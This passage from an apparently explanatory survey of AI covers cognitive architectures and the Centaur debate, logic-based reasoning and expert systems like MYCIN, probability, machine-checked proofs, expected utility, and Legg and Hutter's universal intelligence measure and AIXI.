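where each t is the time since one past use of the fact, d is the rate of forgetting (usually 0.5) and F is a constant. A fact used once, 4 seconds ago, takes 2F to retrieve. If its only use was 100 seconds ago, it takes 10F, but four uses at about that time bring this down to 2.5F. The model therefore predicts how much practice should offset forgetting, and an experimenter can check the prediction with a stopwatch. It also predicts errors. Retrieval fails when activation is below a threshold, and noise sometimes brings up a similar fact instead, so wrong answers should be more common for little-used facts and should tend to resemble the right ones.

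Soar, begun by John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom, chooses its next step differently. All the rules that fit the situation act at once, proposing possible steps and preferences among them, and Soar then selects one. If the preferences don't decide between the steps, Soar creates a subgoal to make the choice and stores the result as a new rule, so that it doesn't have to work out the same choice again. Soar therefore predicts that people get faster with practice and that most of the gain comes early.

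These architectures have covered less of the mind than their designers hoped. One reason, according to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026), is that each new type of experiment typically requires new components. This also weakens the evidence for the architectures, because a modeller who can write new rules for every task and adjust constants such as F has a lot of freedom to fit known results. Predictions made in advance therefore count for more.

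### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, started from data instead of a theory. They rewrote 160 psychology experiments as plain text, including the instructions and what each participant saw and chose. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. They then used imitation learning to create a model called Centaur. They fine-tuned an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, by training it further on Psych-101 to predict each participant's next choice.

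Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants in each experiment for testing. They scored each model by averaging the negative logarithms of the probabilities it had given to the choices people made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without the extra training 0.58, and a collection of existing cognitive models 0.56. A model would get Centaur's score if it gave every actual choice a probability of about 64%, and the cognitive models' score if it gave each about 57%. Centaur did better than the cognitive models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

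The comparison put the cognitive models at some disadvantage. Binz and colleagues used one set of parameter values per model for all participants, although psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately. Centaur, meanwhile, could pick up a participant's habits from the earlier part of the transcript.

Binz and colleagues also tried tasks missing from the training data. Psych-101 includes a game in which spaceships travel to planets in search of treasure. When the same game was about magic carpets instead, Centaur scored 0.51 and the cognitive model 0.61. Centaur had also seen slot machine games with two machines and with more than three. In a game with exactly three, it scored 0.42 and the cognitive model 0.98. Guessing evenly among three options would score 1.10, so the cognitive model had hardly transferred. The training data deliberately left out logical reasoning. On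 logical reasoning questions based on a law school admission test, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92, and there was no cognitive model to compare.

Centaur's predictions also helped estimate how long people take to choose. People tend to respond more slowly when they are less certain what to choose, so Binz and colleagues estimated nearly four million response times from how evenly a model had spread its probabilities. The estimates based on Centaur accounted for 87% of the variation, compared with 77% for the cognitive models. But a separate statistical equation produced these estimates. Centaur itself does about the same amount of computation for an easy choice as for a hard one, so it can identify the choices that people find difficult without going through whatever slows them down.

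### Do good predictions show a shared mechanism?

Bowers and colleagues (2025), in *Centaur: A model without a theory*, object that Binz and colleagues did not test Centaur severely, that it lacks the most basic limits of the human mind, and that psychologists would learn little from it even if it behaved just like a person. In O'Grady's news report *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical* (2025), Jeffrey Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock that agrees with an analogue one but works quite differently inside. His group found that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and they got it to respond in 1 millisecond in a reaction-time test. The digit result is the better evidence, because a language model can look back at every digit in its input, much as a person could with the list still on the table, and training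 on human choices evidently did not remove that advantage.

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, suspected that Centaur predicts key presses mostly from earlier key presses. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They deleted the instructions or replaced them with an instruction to always choose J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models did on all four tasks. It also outperformed them on two of the tasks when Liu and Ding removed everything except the choices.

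Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not understand instructions. Centaur ignored the order to choose J, but this is weak evidence because the rest of the transcript showed a participant pressing other keys. Anyone asked to predict that participant would soon have ignored the order too. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text in every case, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed.

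Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found a more serious problem when they let Centaur make a whole series of choices itself. Predicting one choice at a time can be easy. If a person usually sticks with the same slot machine, predicting that they will repeat their last choice is nearly always right, but a model that plays by that rule will never switch. In the game they used, one machine pays out 80% of the time for 50 rounds and then only 20%. In some runs Centaur never switched. The comparison data for this game came from a simple learning model, not from people, but a player who never reacts to such a change is plainly missing what the game was designed to measure.

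The two teams disagree about another game, in which people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues had already let Centaur play it alone, and reported that it explored about as much as people did and earned a similar score (54.12 points against 52.78). Namazova and colleagues found that the number of turns left did not affect Centaur's choices the way it affects people's. They measured how often Centaur chose the better machine on each turn, which can differ from people's pattern even when the totals are similar.

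The researchers who built Centaur had not answered questions about Liu and Ding's findings when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* In their original paper, they concede part of Bowers's point by saying that the next step is to turn Centaur into a unified theory of cognition. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, notes that an earlier draft of the Centaur paper made a stronger claim, and argues that Centaur leads away from such a theory, towards a model of behaviour without cognition.

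Oh and Gobet's experiments in 2026 count against the simplest version of the shortcut theory. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and hid parts of the text in 27 experiments. Without instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When vague phrases such as "some points" replaced what participants had seen and been told, the models did worse than guessing. This result probably exaggerates how much they relied on the missing details, because a model that merely lacked information could still guess evenly, so the altered text must also have misled them. Still, the models clearly used more than past choices. Oh and Gobet nevertheless agree with the critics that such models explain nothing about how a person arrives at a choice. They would use the models to estimate how predictable people are in a given experiment, and so how much is left for a proper theory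 to explain.

### Theories with human limits

Centaur has already helped to improve one such theory. In an experiment where people chose between two products using four expert ratings, Binz and colleagues began with a simple rule that counts the positive ratings and lets the most reliable expert break ties. They then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted but the rule did not, and found that people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. A revised rule that combines the number of positive ratings with the experts' reliability is simple enough for a reader to follow and fitted the choices about as well as Centaur.

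Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz, who both worked on Centaur, have since built CORE, a model based on psychological principles. *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, 2026) describes the model, which has 452,608 parameters, compared with Centaur's 70 billion. CORE reads an experiment as a sequence of speech sounds and stores only what its memory failed to predict. It has six stacked layers of memory, and its memories fade at a rate that depends on the context. Binz and Schulz trained it on 7,036,442 choices from 137 experiments in Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduced Psych-201, which covers 208,021 people in total.

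CORE predicted new participants' behaviour better than Centaur in 47 of 62 studies. This comparison probably favours CORE, because Binz and Schulz trained it on data from other people in the same experiments but do not say that they retrained Centaur on those data. They also trained a standard neural network of similar design on the same data, which makes for a fairer comparison, and CORE predicted better than that network in all 62 studies. When they used CORE to simulate choices, the kind of test Namazova and colleagues had asked for, it reproduced 50 of 67 effects found in people. It reproduced all 11 effects concerning exploration but only 7 of 12 in language and social judgement, perhaps because it has no information from outside the experiments. It also failed to reproduce some signs of planning ahead, for which it has no mechanism.

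Binz and Schulz admit that CORE's "principles are interpretable, but its computations are not", since training still determines what each layer stores and forgets. But they can test CORE as a theory of the mind by removing one principle at a time and seeing what goes wrong. Without forgetting, CORE predicted people less well and reproduced only 42 of the 67 effects.

A model of human thought needs some features that would be handicaps in most machines, such as forgetting, ACT-R's restriction to one rule at a time, and the faulty subtraction rule that produces 35. Anderson and his colleagues applied such limits in software for teaching mathematics. Their tutoring programs contain rules for common mistakes as well as for correct steps, so they can identify the mistake behind a pupil's wrong answer.

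## How far does correct reasoning take a machine?

If AI means thinking rationally, a machine should not contain the faulty subtraction rule that gives 35. Its rules of inference must never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Textbooks call this the "laws of thought" approach.

Aristotle made the first known attempt to write such laws down. His syllogisms are patterns of argument, such as "all A are B, and all B are C, so all A are C". If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true, whatever A, B and C stand for. But syllogisms cover only a small part of valid reasoning. The standard example, from Augustus De Morgan in the nineteenth century, is that no syllogism leads from "all horses are animals" to "the head of a horse is the head of an animal", although the inference is valid.

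In 1879, Gottlob Frege published a system that could handle such arguments, and later logicians turned it into first-order logic. That logic has names for objects (Tim), predicates for properties and relations (Bird, HeadOf), connectives such as "and", "or" and "not", and quantifiers for "all" and "some". "All birds can fly" becomes ∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x)), which reads "for every x, if x is a bird, then x flies".

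### A proof by resolution

In 1965 John Alan Robinson published resolution, a rule of inference simple enough for a computer to apply over and over. If a conclusion follows from premises in first-order logic, a program can prove it by assuming that it is false and using resolution to find a contradiction.

Suppose the premises are "all birds can fly" and "Tim is a bird", and the conclusion to prove is "Tim can fly". The program first rewrites everything as clauses, which are lists of alternatives joined by "or". "If x is a bird, then x flies" becomes the equivalent clause "x is not a bird, or x flies".

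| Step | Clause | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not Bird(x), or Flies(x) | Premise: all birds can fly |
| 2 | Bird(Tim) | Premise: Tim is a bird |
| 3 | not Flies(Tim) | The conclusion, denied |
| 4 | not Bird(Tim) | Steps 1 and 3, with x = Tim |
| 5 | (nothing left) | Steps 2 and 4 |

Resolution takes two clauses, one containing a statement and the other its negation, cancels that pair and joins whatever remains. In step 4 the program puts Tim in place of x, so "Flies(Tim)" cancels "not Flies(Tim)", leaving only "not Bird(Tim)". In step 5 "not Bird(Tim)" and "Bird(Tim)" cancel, leaving an empty clause, which is a contradiction because it has no alternative that could be true. The premises and the denial therefore can't all be true, so anyone who accepts the premises has to accept that Tim can fly.

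The proof is valid, but Tim may be a penguin. Logic guarantees only that the conclusion is as good as the premises.

### Programs that deduce what to do

McCarthy (1960), in *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed a program called the advice taker that would decide what to do by deduction. It would store its knowledge as sentences in a formal language and deduce further sentences from them. When it deduced an imperative sentence, it would carry out the action. Users could improve the program by telling it facts, without rewriting its code. McCarthy considered a program to have common sense if it automatically deduced a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what it knew and what people told it.

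In McCarthy's main example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to be at the airport. Given premises about where the desk, the car and the airport are, and which distances one can walk or drive, his program, the advice taker, deduces that it should walk to the car. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who heard McCarthy present the paper in 1958, objected that the traveller could instead call a taxi or cancel the trip. He was right that the conclusion didn't follow, and adding premises to exclude taxis would still have left other exceptions. In a progress report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, McCarthy and Minsky describe Lisp, a programming language for manipulating symbolic expressions, in which they meant to write the advice taker. AI researchers used Lisp for decades, but McCarthy never completed the program.

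Expert systems, which apply rules that specialists have supplied about one subject, succeeded by being narrower. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford built the best-known one, MYCIN, in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics. Under one of its several hundred rules, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a staining test), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it belongs to the genus *Bacteroides*.

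MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it collected every rule whose conclusion named an identity and tried to establish each rule's conditions. If another rule could establish a condition, MYCIN tried that rule next, and so on until it needed a fact that only the doctor could supply. A doctor who wondered why a question about oxygen had come up could type "WHY", and the program printed the rule it was trying to apply and the conditions it had already established. A second "WHY" brought up the rule one level higher. These answers were accurate, because MYCIN printed the rules it was running, but they were shallow. William Clancey, who worked on the project, pointed out that MYCIN had a rule against giving tetracycline to young children but no record of the reason, which is that the drug stains growing teeth.

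Victor Yu and colleagues tested MYCIN in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979). MYCIN recommended treatment for ten patients with meningitis from written summaries, as did five members of Stanford's infectious-disease faculty, a fellow, a resident and a medical student. The researchers added the treatment the patients had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions judged all the recommendations without knowing who had made them. MYCIN got 52 of a possible 80 acceptable ratings (65%), the best faculty member got 50 and the student got 24. The faculty averaged 55.5%.

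The difference of two ratings between MYCIN and the best doctor is too small to matter with only ten patients, but MYCIN clearly performed as well as the specialists on these cases. The low scores overall also show how often the specialists disagreed. Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care, partly because a consultation required answering a long series of typed questions.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

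In 1984, McCarthy described a failure of MYCIN. Given a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would have died of dehydration long before the two weeks ended. None of MYCIN's rules covered this, because its developers had assumed a doctor would read the advice.

In 1984 Douglas Lenat began the largest attempt to fill such gaps. His project, Cyc, employed people to write down in logic the things that encyclopaedias leave out because every reader knows them, for example that a person can't be in two places at once. In 1986 Lenat estimated that the job would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Yuxi Liu, in a 2025 essay on the project's history, writes that it had by then produced around 30 million assertions and taken around 2,000 person-years and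 200 million dollars. Liu concludes that Cyc failed, because it never knew enough to learn the rest mostly by reading, as Lenat had promised it would.

Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus assessed Cyc more favourably in 2023. They argued that Cyc could show every step from its premises to its answers while language models could not, and they proposed using each to correct the other. They also reported that Cyc relied on more than a thousand specialised reasoning modules, because general proof methods were too slow with so much knowledge.

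Liu's verdict fits the public record better, although Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, kept most of the system private and outsiders could seldom test it. Cyc had paying customers, so writing knowledge by hand can work for a particular job. For general common sense, language models require far less manual work, because they pick up a great deal of everyday knowledge from text without anyone writing it out as rules. But that knowledge is less useful to a logician, who needs definite premises.

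### Proofs that never end, or take too long

Even with perfect premises, a program may not be able to work out what follows from them. Suppose it knows that Ann is a person and that every person has a mother who is a person, and it tries to prove that Ann is a bird. It can deduce that Ann's mother is a person, then that her grandmother is, and so on forever. People see at once that this is hopeless, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can recognise every hopeless case, which makes first-order logic undecidable. A thorough search will eventually find a proof if the conclusion follows, but it may never stop if the conclusion doesn't, and someone watching can't always tell whether a proof will turn up.

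Dropping quantifiers from the logic avoids undecidability. A program can then check every combination of true and false, but each extra statement doubles the number of combinations. Thirty statements have about a billion combinations, and 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than any computer could check.

For decades most researchers thought this kind of growth was unavoidable. The standard test case is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of values makes every clause in a list true, where each clause has three alternatives. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, says that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, models at OpenAI and at the AI company Anthropic separately proved it false. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for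 3-SAT* (2026) credits the core algorithm to an internal version of its language model, Claude, working without human input. Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since found an elementary 18-page proof.

The discovery has not made logical search any faster in practice. In OpenAI's algorithm, the exponent grows in proportion to n·log log n/√(log n) instead of n. Leaving aside constants, that is still about 0.97n for a million variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's settings that it tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that could fit in a computer. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that the result also brings nothing new for some other hard problems,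 such as finding a travelling salesman's shortest route.

Exponential growth describes the worst case, however. Engineers routinely use programs called SAT solvers on problems with a million variables, such as checking a chip design. This works because real problems tend to have a structure that lets the solver rule out huge numbers of combinations at once.

Checking an answer is much easier than finding one. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow imagines having to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all the groups of 300, but a computer can check a proposed list by looking up just 44,850 pairs. The P versus NP problem, which was still open in December 2026, is whether answers that can be checked quickly can always be found quickly.

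### The frame problem

In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a further difficulty, which arises when a machine reasons about change. Suppose a robot carries a red box from the kitchen to the hall. From a premise about carrying, it can deduce that the box is now in the hall. It can't deduce that the box is still red, because it has no premise that carrying a box leaves its colour unchanged. The builder has to add that premise, another for the box's weight, and another for the kitchen lights. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, this could take nearly 100,000 premises about what each action leaves unchanged.

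The obvious remedy is to let the machine assume that things stay the same unless it has a reason to think otherwise. Ordinary logic can't express this assumption, because a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers therefore devised logics in which it can, but these gave strange results. In a 1987 example by Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a turkey called Fred. A program that selects the story with the fewest unexplained changes should conclude that Fred dies. It can't reach that conclusion, because a story in which the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and Fred survives has just as few unexplained changes.

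Raymond Reiter found a solution for simple settings in 1991. For each property, the builder writes one statement that lists every action that can make it true or false. The property then holds after an action if the action made it true, or if it held before and the action did not make it false. This takes 1,000 statements instead of 100,000. The method works for a warehouse robot with a known set of actions. In an ordinary kitchen, nobody can list everything that might change the colour of a box, so the builder faces the same problem Lenat did.

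### Adding probability

Tim the bird comes from Peharz's (2026) *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)*, which uses him to show how probability differs from logic. Learning that Tim is a bird makes it more likely that he can fly, and then learning that he is sick makes it less likely. In the resolution proof, adding "Tim is sick" to the premises doesn't change the conclusion that he can fly.

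A medical test shows how this works with numbers. Suppose that 1% of people have a certain illness, and that a test detects 90% of the people who have it but also gives a false alarm for 5% of those who don't. Of 10,000 people:

| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Of the 585 people who test positive, 90 are ill, which is about 15%. Many people guess something near 90%, because they overlook how many healthy people there are to produce false alarms. The general formula is Bayes' rule:

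P(ill | positive) = P(positive | ill) × P(ill) / P(positive) = (0.9 × 0.01) / 0.0585 ≈ 0.154

The machine can update the resulting probability when it gets more evidence. If these people take a second test of the same quality, and its errors are independent of the first test's, another positive result raises the probability to about 77% and a negative one lowers it to about 2%. If a harmless antibody sets off both tests, the second result adds much less. MYCIN handled such overlap badly, combining two rules with strengths of 0.6 and 0.7 into 0.6 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.88 even if both rested on much the same observation. The decision to treat a patient with a 15% chance of illness also depends on the effects of the treatment and the illness.

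As Peharz explains, probability gives the same answers as ordinary logic without quantifiers when every probability is 0 or 1. Cox's theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, probability is the only sound way to extend that logic to degrees of plausibility. An argument from betting also supports the rules of probability. Someone who thinks that rain tomorrow is 60% likely, and that no rain is also 60% likely, should be willing to pay 60 pence for each of two tickets, one paying £1 if it rains and the other £1 if it doesn't. That person spends £1.20 and is certain to get back only £1. The argument rules out inconsistent beliefs but doesn't show which consistent ones are accurate.

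Reasoning correctly with probabilities can still require a great deal of computation. Thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in about a billion ways, and in principle each combination needs its own probability. Builders save work by specifying which facts do not affect one another, but Peharz notes that exact calculation is still NP-hard in almost all probabilistic models, which means at least as hard as 3-SAT, a logic problem with no known efficient general solution. Probabilistic circuits, which Peharz studies, avoid this difficulty by restricting the model's structure, so that many kinds of question can be answered exactly in one or a few passes. A standard neural network is fast because it is trained to answer only one question. If it is trained to name a disease from a list of symptoms, nobody can use it to work out which other symptoms a patient is likely to have.

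### Proofs that a machine can check

Mathematics avoids several of these difficulties, because mathematicians choose their premises and the facts in a proof don't change. Finding a proof is still hard, but language models have become good at guessing where to look. Researchers now combine a model with a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean is the most widely used for this purpose. Its kernel, a small part of the program, checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Only the kernel has to meet the "laws of thought" standard. The model can find steps by insight, imitation or luck, because the kernel rejects any wrong step and the model can then try again.

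Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes the largest proof of this kind. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and in 2024 mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard began a project to rewrite it in Lean, which they expected to take years. Dozens of copies of Claude did it in 11 days, with only occasional instructions from a researcher, such as which theorem to work on soon. They wrote 13 million lines and used 29,500 intermediate theorems. An early attempt failed because the copies lost track of the project. They succeeded once they had a shared map of which theorems depended on which.

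Gasarch (2026) warns in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that Lean can only check the theorem someone has typed in, which may differ from the one they meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so "3 − 5 = 0" is a theorem. A program confirmed that Claude's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matched the one already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Szeider read the Lean statement behind OpenAI's 3-SAT result and found it correct, though for a slightly weaker bound than the paper's.

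New results in specialised fields have no existing statement to compare with. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to withstand quantum computers. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the encryption is secure as long as nobody can quickly solve certain problems about the lattice, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position. Three of the papers support the security of such systems, and the fourth describes a new quantum attack on lattices with extra algebraic structure. Lean has checked the proofs, but *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that only AI models have compared the formal statements with the papers.

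The attack also shows that a correct theorem can have little practical effect. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, the computation the attack needs grows much more slowly than experts had expected as n, one measure of the lattice, increases. But the current American standards keep n at 256 and increase a different parameter to become more secure. Breaking even their weakest versions this way would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still recommends that organisations keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far less effort. None of the four proofs contains this comparison of risks.

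## What does it mean for a machine to act rationally?

To compare risks, one has to know how likely each outcome is and how much it matters. Take the patient who had a 15.4% chance of being ill after a positive test. Suppose the untreated illness does 100 points of harm, and a treatment always cures it but has side effects that do 10 points of harm. Treating the patient does 10 points of harm for certain. Doing nothing does an expected 0.154 × 100 = 15.4 points of harm, so the doctor should treat. If the side effects did 20 points of harm, the doctor should do nothing.

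The doctor holds the same belief in both cases and reached it by valid reasoning, but the best action differs. Correct reasoning alone therefore does not settle what to do. An agent also needs a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how good or bad the outcome is. The expected utility of an action a is

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a, e) × U(s)

Here s ranges over the possible outcomes, P(s | a, e) is the probability of s if the agent does a and has evidence e, and U(s) is the utility of s, with losses counted as negative. A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

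An agent can use the same calculation to decide whether to gather more information. Suppose that treatment costs 10 points and the doctor can repeat the test before deciding. There is an 18% chance of another positive result, in which case the doctor treats the patient at a cost of 10. If the result is negative, the chance of illness falls to about 2%, and doing nothing has an expected cost of about 1.9. The expected cost after retesting is therefore 3.3, compared with 10 for treating at once, so the second test is worthwhile if it costs less than 6.7 points.

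In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's choices between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, utilities can be assigned to the outcomes so that the person always picks the gamble with the highest expected utility. One condition is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Their approach also gives utilities a definite meaning by providing a way to measure them. If a patient would accept a treatment's side effects to escape an 11% risk of the untreated illness, but not to escape a 9% risk, the side effects count as a loss of about 10 points on a scale where the illness is a loss of 100. The theorem sets no standard for which wants are better, so a machine can be perfectly rational in pursuing an objective that its builders specified wrongly.

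Acting rationally also differs from succeeding. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or No?" You get the note only if you say yes. After twelve rounds you have worked this out, so you say yes again, and he shoots you, as he had always planned to do at the thirteenth yes. Someone less intelligent might have missed the pattern, said no and lived. Yes was still the rational answer, because nothing you had seen suggested otherwise.

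### Two reasons for preferring this definition

Russell and Norvig build their textbook around rational agents partly because acting rationally is a more general idea than reasoning correctly. Correct inference is only one way to act well, and sometimes it isn't the best way. A person who touches a hot stove does better to pull away by reflex than to deduce that pulling away is wise. In other situations, nobody can prove which action is right, but the agent still has to do something.

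Their other reason is that the standard is exact enough to derive designs from. In the medical example, treating is better whenever the probability of illness is greater than the cost of treatment divided by the cost of the illness. A program that makes this comparison is provably the best possible for the problem, as long as the probabilities and costs are right. A builder couldn't derive a program this way from "Decide as a good doctor would" without first finding out what good doctors do. But the exact standard requires somebody to supply the utilities, and in most real problems nobody has a list of all the outcomes.

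### Performance across all environments

A program that makes one comparison well is rational in a very narrow setting, but few people would call it intelligent. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that would apply to any agent. They started from an informal definition distilled from dozens of others: intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

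They describe every task as an exchange between an agent and an environment. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. In their example, the Two Coins Game, somebody tosses two 50-cent coins each round, and the player guesses how many heads will come up. A player who guesses correctly keeps both coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is either $1 or nothing. The table shows the expected reward per round.

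| Guess | Fair coins | Coins that land heads 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No heads | $0.25 | $0.04 |
| One head | $0.50 | $0.32 |
| Two heads | $0.25 | $0.64 |

A player who doesn't know which coins are in use should start with one head, keep count, and switch to two heads if heads keep coming up.

To get from single games to a general measure, Legg and Hutter add up an agent's performance in every environment that a computer could simulate:

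Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent: a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards |
| μ | An environment: a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment |
| K(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity |
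| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit |
| Σ | The sum over all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

The limit on total reward means that each environment has to fix in advance how much later rewards count, by how it spreads its rewards over time. This can determine which of two agents is better. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that soon finds a way to earn 0.9 a round with one that earns 0.2 a round for 80 rounds while it explores and then 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the quick agent is ahead by about 90 to 36, but the explorer overtakes it at around round 640. To stay within a limit, the Two Coins Game would need smaller and smaller prizes. If the prize starts at 50 cents and halves each round, an agent that always guesses one head with fair coins can expect $0.50 in total.

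The weights are needed because infinitely many environments cannot all have an equal share. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, following Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers but then gives 58, an answer that would be marked wrong in an intelligence test. An agent that expects simple patterns therefore gets a higher Υ.

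If only the two coin games existed, with halving prizes, and the biased game took two more bits to describe, the fair game would count four times as much. An agent that always guessed one head would score 4 × 0.50 + 0.32 = 2.32 in relative terms, and one that always guessed two heads would score 4 × 0.25 + 0.64 = 1.64. An agent that adjusted its guesses sensibly to what it saw would beat both.

Universal intelligence is a much broader standard than rational action in a given task. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would score very low, because chess is only one environment and takes a fairly long program to describe. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would score higher. Stockfish must also score very low, because it acts rationally at chess but cannot learn to guess "one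 head" in a game of predicting how many heads come up when two coins are tossed.

### Estimating the measure

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute K(μ) for every environment. To confirm that a program is the shortest, one would have to know what every shorter program eventually does, and some of them run forever without giving any sign of it. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated Υ by sampling. They used randomly generated programs in a tiny programming language as environments. Short programs come up more often, so the sampling itself gives simpler environments more weight, as Υ requires. They discarded any program that ran for too long, and reversed the rewards half the time so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

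With 100,000 rounds in each environment, the agents ranked as Legg and Veness had expected. One that only tracked the average reward of each action came near the bottom, and the most sophisticated learner came top, although it lost its lead in shorter trials. This is a useful check that the measure gives sensible results, but Legg and Veness acknowledge that it cannot show the measure is right, because they already had a view about which agents were more intelligent.

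They were more worried about the choice of programming language, or reference machine. In a language built around lists, environments that involve lists have short descriptions and so get more weight. Switching languages changes K(μ) by no more than the length of an interpreter, a program written in one language that runs programs written in the other. Legg and Hutter expect this length to be small for reasonable languages. But the weights are powers of two, so even a 100-bit interpreter could change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Legg and Veness got much the same results after several small changes to their language, but did not try a very different one.

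### AIXI

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible Υ in 2000, and named it AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is. At the start, each hypothesis has the weight 2^(−K(μ)). After any history h of actions, observations and rewards, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

w(μ | h) is proportional to 2^(−K(μ)) × P(h | μ)

where P(h | μ) is the probability that environment μ would have responded as the real one did. AIXI then compares all possible plans, including plans that depend on what it sees later, and carries out the first action of the plan π that maximises

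Σ w(μ | h) × V(π, μ | h)

where V now counts only future reward. This is an expected utility, with reward as the utility. Before anything has happened, the sum is proportional to Υ(π), so AIXI gets the highest Υ by construction.

A miniature AIXI with only the two coin games as hypotheses starts with 80% of the weight on fair coins and guesses one head. If both coins land heads, which happens 25% of the time with fair coins and 64% with biased ones, the weight on biased coins rises from 20% to 39%. One head is still the better guess, with a 43% chance of being right against 40% for two heads. If both coins land heads again, the weight on biased coins reaches 62%. Two heads now has a 49% chance of being right and one head 39%, so the agent switches to guessing two heads.

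In this game the player sees the coins whatever it guesses, but in other settings an agent often has to give up some reward to learn anything. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring because it values information as the doctor valued a second test, by how much it is expected to improve later decisions. It stops exploring when the expected improvement no longer makes up for the lost reward.

### What researchers have proved about it

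According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over all computable environments using AIXI's weights. It need not be the best agent in any particular environment. For example, a chess program could beat it at chess. AIXI's method of prediction also has the smallest total error on average over the same environments, which makes it the most efficient possible way to learn from data.

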